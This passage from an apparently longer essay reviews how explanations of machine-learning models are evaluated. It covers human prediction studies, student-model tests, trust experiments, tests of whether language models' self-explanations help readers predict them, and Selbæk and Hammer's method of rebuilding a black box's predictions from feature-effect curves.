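The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. One model judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive, and the other used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tested four methods:

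- Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the model's output whenever it applies.
- Prototype is a classifier that decides by similarity to a known case and shows that case, much like the bird-recognition network that Rudin recommends.
- Decision Boundary edits the case step by step until the output flips.
- Composite combines the other four.

The table shows how many percentage points each method added to people's accuracy at predicting the model. The first two columns and the last two divide the same predictions in different ways.

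| | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the twenty gains are statistically significant: LIME on the census records (p = .014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = .032). With twenty comparisons at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped anyone, so the evidence for these two is fairly weak. The evidence against the others is also weak, because there were only about four tests for each combination of method and dataset, and most margins of error are around ten points either way. *Explain, Edit, and Understand*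 (2021) describes a similar result for a model that answers questions about pictures, where highlighting parts of the image did not help people predict its answers.

One of the failures shows how low fidelity can mislead people. The model rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive. After an edit replaced three words, the model rated the review as negative. LIME had given all three words tiny weights, so its formula implied that the edit would make no difference. People saw explanations from the various methods, and only 7 of their 13 responses were right.

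Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model had reached its output. Composite was among the highest-rated methods, although it barely improved people's predictions on the census records. Hase and Bansal found no sign that people predicted better when they rated an explanation highly. Asking people whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well they predict the model.

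### Replacing the person with a student model

People are slow to train and expensive to test. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, replaced them with a machine-learning model, in the same arrangement of teacher and student that distillation uses. During training, one copy of the student also sees an explanation of each of the teacher's outputs, and another copy doesn't. Neither sees explanations during the test, so an explanation can't simply reveal the answer. The value of the explanations is then

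A(student trained with explanations, teacher) − A(student trained without, teacher)

where A is the student's fidelity to the teacher on the test cases. The explanation no longer has to be a surrogate itself, and earns credit for helping the student become a better one.

The teacher was a language model that classified 93.5% of film reviews correctly. Each explanation marked the 10% of words that a method rated most important. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven methods, including LIME, *attention* (the weights the network gives to words) and *integrated gradients* (which adds up the output's response as the input changes gradually from blank to the actual text). They also tried randomly chosen words and a deliberate cheat, which marked the opening words of a review for "positive" and the words just after them for "negative".

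The table compares two students, BERT and BiLSTM, both trained on 4,000 reviews to predict the teacher's output and the marked words together. BERT had already been trained on a large amount of text, and BiLSTM is an older and weaker design.

| Words marked during training | BERT student agrees with teacher | BiLSTM student agrees with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 71.1% |
| Random | 94.1% | 75.8% |
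| Cheat | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 94.0% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 94.5% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 96.0% | 78.1% |

Attention did best in most of the experiments, followed by integrated gradients. The weaker student improved by 7.0 points with attention but also by 4.7 with random words, so much of the benefit may have come from the extra exercise of marking words, regardless of which ones. The cheat did as well as LIME. These scores are probably noisy, but random words are a fairer baseline than no explanation.

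A more basic objection is that a strong student may supply what the explanation lacks. Suppose an explanation marks "slow-moving" in a negative review. From pretraining, BERT already associates the word with complaints and with similar words such as "tedious", though the explanation contains neither fact. A student without that pretraining would learn only to look for "slow-moving". The score therefore depends on both the explanation and what the student had already learned.

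A good explanation can also look worthless if the student is strong enough to learn the teacher's behavior from examples alone. Integrated gradients added 7.7 points for a BiLSTM student and 0.9 for a BERT student. On questions about a passage, explanations added 7.9 points for a student with 250 examples and nothing for one with 16,000. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over many different students. This makes the ranking of methods less arbitrary, but doesn't show which student most resembles the person who will read the explanation.

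Their own check with people suggests that none of them does. Thirty crowdworkers each saw 60 reviews, 40 of them with explanations, and predicted the model's output on the other 20. They were right 68% of the time after seeing LIME's explanations, 69% with attention and 75% with random words. The differences were not statistically significant. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) treats the mismatch between these results and the student test's as confirmation that the test doesn't reproduce what happens with people.

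Using a machine also gives up much of what made this standard different from fidelity. As Pruthi and colleagues note, a student could imitate the teacher perfectly if the "explanation" were a complete list of the teacher's weights, which no person could use. They rule this out by allowing only formats that people can read, so they assume comprehensibility and don't measure it. (Selbæk and Hammer's method dispenses with the student too, and builds a predictor from the explanation itself.)

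### What makes people trust a model

Most people who receive an explanation decide how far to rely on the model without ever being tested on the explanation. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied accuracy and fidelity separately to see how each affects that decision.

Papenmeier and colleagues asked participants to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then to label them again while seeing a classifier's predictions. They used three classifiers, which were right on 97%, 76% and 3% of tweets, and trained the worst one on reversed labels. Some participants saw four highlighted words that had driven the prediction, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlighting. To check fidelity, the researchers gave each classifier only the four words. It made the same prediction at least 97% of the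 time with the faithful words and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones. The table gives the average trust that 286 participants reported in a questionnaire.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy mattered most. Low fidelity cost the middling classifier some trust, but no explanation raised the reported trust in any classifier.

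The 97% classifier was wrong on about one tweet in each set. Participants who had labelled that tweet correctly switched to the classifier's wrong answer 36% of the time with faithful highlighting, 17% with random highlighting and 6% with none. Each group had only about 30 people, so these percentages are rough. Still, the faithful explanation seems to have made people more likely to copy the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the word that had misled the classifier also misled them when they saw it highlighted.

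The 3%-accurate classifier always gives the opposite answer to the 97%-accurate one, so anyone who noticed could predict it just as easily. But when shown no explanations, people rated its predictability at 2.1, compared with 3.2 for the more accurate one. They seem to have judged how predictable a model was by how often it was right. Asking people whether they can predict a model may therefore measure the model's accuracy.

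### Predicting language models from their own explanations

A language model's plain-English explanations are easy to read but hard to score for fidelity because they aren't formulas. Counterfactual simulation instead tests whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to other questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader will expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was right. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) scores explanations by how often the model's answers match such expectations, counting only the questions to which the explanation implies an answer.

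Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a large version of this test on 18 language models. Each model judged cases such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will resign, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The similar cases were mostly real records that differed from the original in one or two features. The score is

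gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, they have gained 6 of the 20 percentage points they could have gained, or 30%.

Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. But roughly 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women switched places, it swerved, even though the numbers were still equal.

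Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. They take the difference as evidence that models have some private knowledge of their own reasoning, which may be right. But nearly nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model without access to that reasoning, so most of the gain is not evidence that a model is reporting how it reached its answer. A borrowed explanation can still be roughly true, because models trained on similar text may weigh symptoms in similar ways.

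Whether an explanation counts as good also depends on how strong the predictor is. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour in ordinary use. One model, for example, misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the program's parameters. When Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether such edits would change the behaviour, it did no better with three tools that read the model's internal activity than with the conversation alone. A strong predictor may not have needed the help, but the tools were also weak, since they rarely linked a cause to the behaviour. In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain themselves, and the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

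Evidence from people is scarcer and less encouraging. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some people abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

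### Predicting well from a false account

The strongest argument for this standard is that it can detect whether an explanation is usable. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used one attribution method to find the text that mattered most to a model's answer, then gave that text to a language model that had to predict the answer to another question. Showing the most important sentence raised exact matches by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model, while showing the most important word changed them by about a point at most. A test of whether the method had found the right part of the text could easily miss this difference.

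However, people can predict a model well from a false account of it. In the river-district example, an officer who wrongly believes that the black box bases its decisions on the branch will predict every decision in the records. A counterfactual test may not reveal his mistake. If the altered cases come from real records, as in the main experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the district and the branch always change together, so he still predicts every case correctly. Mayne and colleagues had a good reason to avoid invented cases, which can be medically absurd, but this means their test can miss this kind of error.

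The error may not matter to an officer who only wants to know which applications to expect back, but it matters to an applicant who asks him why she was rejected.

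## Rebuilding predictions from an explanation and scoring them on both targets

Selbæk and Hammer's 2026 method tests explanations without people or student models. They reason that if an explanation describes how a black box uses its features, an analyst should be able to rebuild the box's predictions from it. So they turn each explanation into a predictor and score both its fidelity and its accuracy on held-out cases. Tan and colleagues had scored explanations on both targets in 2018, but their best explanations were additive models trained to match the black box, while Selbæk and Hammer don't train anything.

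### From curves to a predictor

The method works on explanations that consist of one curve per feature. Each curve shows how far a given value of the feature moves the prediction above or below the average. To predict the risk of a new applicant, the analyst reads each curve at her value, adds up the readings, and adds the black box's average prediction:

g(x) = b̄ + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_p(x_p)

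Here b̄ is the average prediction, p is the number of features, and each c is a curve shifted to average zero. The average prediction sets the overall level and is the only number that doesn't come from the curves.

Selbæk and Hammer compare four explanation methods. Partial dependence already produces curves, but when features are correlated, it runs the black-box model on some applicants with very unlikely combinations of values.

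*Accumulated local effects* (ALE) is a way of drawing curves without those applicants, proposed by Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. To draw the curve for income, the analyst sorts the applicants into narrow income bands. For each applicant in the band from $40,000 to $42,000, he runs the box once with her income at the bottom of the band and once with it at the top, and leaves her other features alone. The average difference is the local effect of income in that band. The height of the curve at income x is the sum of the local effects up to x:

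ALE(x) = Σ_k average of [b(top of band k, other features) − b(bottom of band k, other features)] − constant

The sum runs over the income bands up to the one that contains x, each average covers the applicants in one band, and the constant makes the curve average zero. Each applicant's income changes only within her own band, so the black box rarely receives an implausible combination of inputs.

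Averaging the predictions for real applicants at each income would be simpler, but it would mix the effect of income with the effects of everything correlated with it. In Apley's example, a model computes x₁ + x₂², and the two features are nearly equal. The average prediction at a given x₁ includes x₂², so the curve for x₁ would show both effects. ALE uses differences between predictions, and x₂² cancels because it appears in both terms.

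SHAP and LIME explain one case at a time, so rebuilding predictions from them takes an extra step. Selbæk and Hammer divide each feature's values into 20 bands and average the SHAP attributions within each band to get a curve. For LIME, they multiply each feature's weight in the local formula by the feature's value, which gives a contribution they can average in the same way.

### A black box with two features

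Suppose a lender's black box uses only whether an applicant missed a payment last year and whether her debts are high. A quarter of applicants fall into each of the four combinations, so the two features are independent. The average predicted risk is 20% for people who didn't miss a payment and 40% for people who did. Subtracting the overall average of 30% gives a partial dependence curve for missed payments with values of −10 and +10 percentage points. The average is 15% for people without high debts and 45% for people with them, so the values for debts are −15 and +15.

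| Applicant | Black box | Rebuilt from the curves | Rebuilt from curves half the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 5% | 17.5% |
| Missed payment only | 20% | 25% | 27.5% |
| High debts only | 30% | 35% | 32.5% |
| Both | 60% | 55% | 42.5% |
| R² against the black box | 1 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

Every rebuilt prediction is off by five points, because a missed payment adds 10 points of risk when debts are low and 30 when they are high, and no sum of two separate effects can reproduce that difference. ALE gives the same curves here, because a missed payment adds 20 points on average, which is the distance from −10 to +10.

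The last column comes from an explanation whose curves have the right shape but are half the right size. LIME tends to have this fault because its default settings shrink the weights towards zero.

An analyst could correct the fault by fitting a multiplier to each curve. A multiplier of 2 would raise the score from 0.70 to 0.93, but the improvement would come from the analyst, not the explanation. Multipliers could also correct curves that are upside down. An explanation in which missed payments and high debts both lower the risk has an R² of −2.79, and multipliers of −1 would raise it to 0.93. Selbæk and Hammer therefore leave every multiplier at 1 in their main score and use fitted multipliers only for diagnosis.

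They also warn against one way of using SHAP to predict a new applicant's risk, because it doesn't test the explanation. The analyst would find similar applicants in the training data, add up each one's SHAP attributions, average the totals with more weight on the closest applicants, and add back the baseline. Each total plus the baseline equals the black box's prediction for that applicant, so the result is just a weighted average of the box's predictions. If two neighbours have predicted risks of 20% and 32%, and the nearer one gets three quarters of the weight, the result is 23% whatever the individual attributions are.

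The same interpolation makes some sense for LIME, because each of LIME's local formulas contains weights that can give a prediction for a new case. But it didn't work well, reaching an average R² of 0.463 against the black boxes, compared with 0.540 for LIME's averaged curves.

### The best additive summary

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves has the lowest average squared distance from the black box's outputs of any additive summary.

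The two-feature example shows why. The curves miss a combination effect of +5 for applicants with both problems or neither, and −5 for applicants with only one. Among people who missed a payment, half have low debts and half have high debts, so the effect averages zero. Moving the curve up for this group would bring it closer to the black box for half of them and take it farther away by the same amount for the other half, so the group's total squared error would rise. The same is true of every group defined by one feature.

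In general, let g be the sum of the partial dependence curves and a any other additive predictor. With independent features, whatever g misses averages zero at each value of each feature, so it is uncorrelated with the difference between g and a. Therefore

E[(b − a)²] = E[(b − g)²] + E[(g − a)²]

The first term on the right doesn't depend on a, and the second is smallest when a equals g. This has the same form as the relation between a forecast and the true average outcome m, with the black box in place of the outcome.

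Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, attribute the basic result behind the theorem to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948 and Charles Stone in 1994. It splits a function of independent features into a constant, one effect per feature, and effects for pairs and larger groups, none of which overlap. Selbæk and Hammer's contribution is to use this result to measure how much of a black box an additive explanation can capture. If the best additive summary has an R² of 0.93, the missing 7% consists of interactions, and the explanation method is not at fault for leaving them out.

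The theorem also implies that SHAP offers no advantage over partial dependence when features are independent. Ferrere and colleagues note that in this case each SHAP attribution is the feature's own effect plus an equal share of every interaction involving it. For a missed payment, an applicant with high debts gets 10 + 2.5 and one with low debts gets 10 − 2.5. The average is 10, the value on the partial dependence curve.

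### What correlation changes

The proof requires the features to be independent. Apley gives an example in which they can be correlated. The model computes x₁ · x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. The partial dependence curves are flat. When x₁ is fixed at 2, the average of 2x₂ over the whole population is zero, and the average is also zero for every other value of x₁.

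But if the features are positively correlated, x₁ and x₂ are usually both high or both low in real cases. The product is large either way, so a U-shaped curve would describe the model's outputs quite well. Apley shows that the ALE curve for each feature is ρ(x² − 1). Averaged SHAP attributions give a curve of the same shape at half the height, and the best additive predictor's curve is between the two in height. The table shows the resulting R² against the model.

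| Correlation ρ | Partial dependence | ALE | Averaged SHAP | Best additive predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

When the two features have a correlation of 0.85, partial dependence misses a pattern that accounts for nearly all the variation in the outputs. ALE captures the pattern, but both of its curves contain it, so adding them overstates it. SHAP divides the output between the two features, so its sum is about right. But at a correlation of 0.3, ALE does better than SHAP.

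SHAP succeeds here only because of the averaging step. For every case, SHAP gives both features the same attribution, half the difference between the output and its average. The U shape appears only when the analyst averages those attributions over real cases with similar values of x₁.

Selbæk and Hammer tested the theorem on artificial data with eight features and 2,000 cases, where they could set the correlation themselves. If partial dependence is already optimal, fitting a multiplier to each curve should not raise its held-out R². With independent features, the change was within 0.4% for three of their four kinds of model, however strong the interactions were. For random forests the score fell slightly, by 1.5% to 4.1%. As the correlation rose, the multipliers began to help:

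| Correlation | Gradient boosting | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.4% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.60 | 4.8% | 18.0% | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| 0.85 | 7.1% | 59.0% | 3.9% | 38.0% |

(Gradient boosting, like a random forest, combines many decision trees. A support vector machine, as they used it, makes smooth predictions from a case's similarity to selected training cases.)

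An analyst can therefore use the gain from fitting as a quick warning that correlated features are distorting the curves. The gain doesn't measure the correlation, since the same data gave 3.9% for one kind of model and 59% for another. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but haven't tested, that tree models are less affected because their predictions for unlikely combinations of features stay within the range of values they learned, while smooth models can extrapolate to extreme values.

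### Fidelity on real data

The main experiment used 13 real datasets, ranging in size from 270 heart patients to 8,192 records of computer activity. Others covered spam, wine quality, house prices and the strength of concrete. Selbæk and Hammer trained the four kinds of black box on each dataset and repeated everything with 20 random splits into training and test data, giving 1,040 combinations. They treated the dataset as the unit in their significance tests because different splits of the same records are not independent experiments.

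They also used nine artificial designs. Five had independent features and interactions of increasing strength, three had increasing correlation, and one had a numerical outcome instead of yes-or-no.

The table gives the average R² against the black boxes on the real data. For the last column, each curve's values were shuffled, so the effect of a $20,000 income might end up at $90,000.

| Explanation | Nothing fitted | Fitted multipliers | Shuffled curves, nothing fitted |
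|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

Shuffling pushed every score below zero, so the score depends on the effects the curves assign to particular values. SHAP was significantly better than the other three methods, and LIME was significantly worse. ALE and partial dependence did not differ significantly (p = 0.78).

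Fitting the multipliers reduces SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of partial dependence's disadvantage came from the size of its curves, not their shape. The size matters to someone who adds up the effects, but much less to someone who looks at a plot to see whether risk rises with debt. LIME improved the most with fitting, from 0.540 to 0.762, as expected given its shrunken weights.

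Selbæk and Hammer attribute the ranking entirely to whether features are correlated. On the five artificial designs with independent features, SHAP scored 0.005 lower than partial dependence, and it scored lower on all five. It scored higher on 12 of the 13 real datasets. This fits the theorem, but the real datasets differ from the artificial ones in many other ways. Tan and colleagues' results are less uniform. Their partial dependence curves were closer to the network than averaged SHAP on the loan scores (an error of 3.85 against 4.83) but further from it on the Magic data (3.17 against 2.15).

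Selbæk and Hammer dropped a dataset of telescope readings because the partial dependence curves for one support vector machine did so badly that they dominated every average. Dropping it probably improved the overall results for partial dependence. They acknowledge that this case was the clearest real example of the failure their theorem describes.

They also tested whether SHAP does better only because of its averaging step, which partial dependence doesn't have. As a control, they averaged the black box's own predictions in the same way, without attributions, and fitted multipliers to the resulting curves. These reached 0.781, less than each of the three better explanation methods with fitted multipliers, although the difference from ALE was not significant at the 5% level. They conclude that SHAP's advantage comes from its attributions.

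The control shows that averaging alone doesn't match SHAP. But the control needed fitted multipliers, since the unfitted curves would have counted the same signal many times over, and with fitted multipliers SHAP's lead is only 0.018. It is still unclear how much of the 0.096 comes from the averaging step, though in the x₁ · x₂ example all of SHAP's lead comes from that step. Two versions of SHAP for tree models, which handle correlated features differently, scored within 0.0004 of each other.

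The partial dependence score is also a less useful benchmark on real data than the theorem implies. When features are independent, no additive explanation can score higher than partial dependence, but on the real datasets SHAP scored nearly 0.1 higher. An analyst who gets a score of 0.70 for partial dependence therefore can't tell from this number alone how much of the missing 30% is due to interactions and how much to distortion.

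### Accuracy on real data

Selbæk and Hammer then used the AUC to score the same rebuilt predictions against the actual outcomes. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Predictor | AUC against the outcome |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the outcome | 0.900 |
| SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
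| Linear model trained on the outcome | 0.883 |
| ALE curves | 0.870 |
| LIME curves | 0.845 |

They write that the explanations rank in the same order on accuracy as on fidelity. SHAP is first and LIME last on both, but ALE and partial dependence swap places. ALE is ahead of partial dependence by 0.011 on fidelity and behind it by 0.020 on accuracy.

The reversal is weak evidence that the two targets conflict. ALE's lead on fidelity could easily have been chance, so the ranking may not have reversed at all. The two scores also cover different data, because an AUC requires a yes-or-no outcome and only eight of the 13 datasets have one. The gap in accuracy looks more solid because the intervals around the two figures don't overlap, but those intervals reflect only the random divisions of the data, not differences between datasets.

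Still, an analyst who wanted a readable forecasting formula and picked ALE for its slightly higher fidelity would get worse forecasts than from partial dependence or an ordinary linear model. Selbæk and Hammer's results support the claim that the best and worst methods were the same on both targets, but they don't support using fidelity to choose between two methods with similar scores.

The differences between methods look much smaller on accuracy than on fidelity, partly because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. In the example with missed payments and debts, the black box, the rebuilt predictor and the version with halved curves all rank the four kinds of applicant in the same order, so they would have the same AUC even though their R² scores are 1, 0.93 and 0.70.

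Selbæk and Hammer point out that the SHAP curves recover most of the black boxes' performance. The share is about 95%, measured from the guessing level of 0.5. But the linear model recovers about 92% without a black box or an explanation, so these tasks leave little room for an explanation to do better than the linear model.

### Testing the metrics on damaged explanations

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested fidelity metrics on explanations they took to be perfect, which left some doubt about whether the explanations or the metrics were at fault. Selbæk and Hammer avoided this doubt by damaging explanations on purpose. They either added random noise to the curves, with a typical size of half, one or two times each curve's own variation, or shuffled the curves' values. Then they checked how often each metric gave the intact explanation a better score than the damaged one, which would happen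 50% of the time by chance.

| Metric | What it measures | Noise at half the curve's variation | Noise at twice the curve's variation | Shuffled | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether resetting features with large attributions changes the output most | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Rebuilt predictions | R² against the black box | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
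| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the case changes slightly | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | Whether the attributions predict how the output responds to small changes | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | How far the attributions concentrate on a few features | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Complexity | How widely the attributions spread over the features | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

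Selbæk and Hammer's own score did about as well as faithfulness correlation, and they don't claim it is better. Faithfulness correlation had scored Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' supposedly perfect explanations below the maximum. The two findings are compatible, because a metric can rank a good explanation above a bad one without giving the good one the maximum score.

The damaged explanation usually scored better on sparseness and complexity, which are not meant to measure faithfulness. Noise tends to inflate a few attributions at random, which makes the explanation look more concentrated. An explanation can focus on three features and be wrong about all of them, so a high sparseness score isn't evidence of quality unless the analyst has checked faithfulness separately.

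Infidelity is more troubling, because researchers do use it to measure faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give its formula:

infidelity = average of ( Σ_j φ_j I_j − [b(x) − b(x − I)] )²

Here I is a small random change to the case and φ_j is the attribution of feature j. Lower infidelity is better. Infidelity gave the shuffled explanation the better score about two thirds of the time. Selbæk and Hammer say this is because shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects and infidelity mostly tests size. That would explain why the unshuffled explanation scored better only about 50% of the time, but not why it did so only 34.7% of the time.

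The formula itself may be part of the problem. It multiplies each attribution by a change in the feature, which for small changes works only if the attribution is a slope, but a curve gives the feature's contribution. If a model computes 2x, and x averages zero, the correct contribution at x = 3 is 6. When x falls by 0.1, the output falls by 0.2, but the formula predicts a fall of 0.6, so a correct contribution can get a bad score.

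*DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, also found that infidelity's rankings were unrelated to those of other faithfulness metrics. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity and two other common criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that such criteria require different things of an explanation, so an analyst has to justify the choice of criterion by the purpose at hand. This is a good reason to tolerate some disagreement between metrics, but it is hard to think of a purpose that a shuffled curve would serve better.

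The test favours max-sensitivity because all the damage makes the curves jagged. Max-sensitivity gives better scores to explanations that barely change between similar cases, so it detects jaggedness easily. It would also give a perfect score to an explanation with identical attributions for every applicant. Smooth damage, such as swapping the curves of two features, would have been a harder test. Selbæk and Hammer admit that damaging curves may favour scores computed from curves, including their own.

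Their score can also fail to identify which feature the box uses, and this test can't reveal that failure. In the river-district example, a curve that attributes the box's recorded decisions to the branch rebuilds them exactly as well as one that attributes them to the district, so internal fidelity still needs a separate test.

### The reading against Rudin

Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin's advice to replace black boxes with interpretable models. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for the interpretable additive model and 0.895 for predictions from the SHAP curves. They infer that a lender who keeps the black box and explains it gets the extra accuracy and loses little of what the additive model would have shown.

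The first comparison is fair but limited evidence. The readable model they tried was less accurate on these datasets, which is consistent with Rudin's view, since she denies only that a readable model must be less accurate. But they tried only one kind besides the linear model, and it can't represent interactions between features. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a readable model that can. For bicycle rentals, it fits one curve for the hour of the day on working days and another for days off. On those data it closed 83% of the gap in error between a plain additive model and one that includes pairs of features. On 24 datasets it never did worse than the plain additive model.

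Other comparisons also suggest that a single additive model represents Rudin's side poorly. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them on yes-or-no problems, so a lender would need to try several. It also describes *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability. The 0.917 figure, meanwhile, is an average over four kinds of black box, and a lender would use the best one. The true gap between a readable model and a black box could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.017.

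In the second comparison, the SHAP curves and the additive model predicted outcomes about equally well. This result doesn't address Rudin's main objection, that an explanation may misdescribe the black box. The SHAP curves had a fidelity R² of 0.798 over all 13 datasets, so they left about a fifth of the variation in the black boxes' outputs unexplained. The additive model's curves describe it completely because the model is made up of those curves.

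Suppose the lender's black box rejects an applicant because she has both a missed payment and high debts, when either alone would have been acceptable. The rebuilt forecast may be nearly right, but she can't tell from the two curves that the combination was decisive. Had the lender used an additive model instead, the combination would have played no part in the decision. Much of the black box's extra accuracy probably also comes from interactions, so the lender would be keeping it for the part of its behaviour that the curves can't explain.

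Selbæk and Hammer defend the explanations with their theorem. They say that only correlation degrades partial dependence, and that the correlations typical of real data lower its R² by 1% to 2%. That figure matches their artificial data with a correlation of 0.30. But on their 13 real datasets, fitted multipliers raised the R² of partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, or about 15%. For SHAP the gain was about 3%. Their reassurance is therefore much too strong for partial dependence, and the theorem does not guarantee SHAP's accuracy on correlated data.

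They offer a way to quantify the choice between a black box and a readable model. A lender can train a black box and several readable models, rebuild the black box's predictions from its explanation, and measure how much accuracy the black box adds and how much of its behaviour the explanation misses. They don't claim to have settled the dispute, and they accept that a fidelity score doesn't show whether an applicant can contest a decision.

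### Interactions and readability

Because the method adds up separate curves, an explanation gets no credit for describing an interaction. Selbæk and Hammer chose this restriction deliberately, since a more flexible predictor might score well because of its own flexibility. They could add curves for pairs of features and the theorem would still hold, but the 57 features in their spam data make 1,596 pairs. Choosing which pairs to keep would bring back the fitting they wanted to avoid.

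The score also doesn't measure whether people can understand the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer note that a method could spread its information over forty features, score well and be useless in practice. They recommend measuring complexity alongside fidelity, though their test shows that the usual complexity scores need careful interpretation.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that even some models that researchers class as readable, additive models with pairs of features, learn such irregular surfaces that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike restricts each surface to a simple bell shape, which kept accuracy close to that of ordinary additive models on six datasets. Selbæk and Hammer's score would give no credit for the simpler shape, because a jagged curve and a smooth one would get the same mark if they rebuilt the black box's predictions equally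 well.
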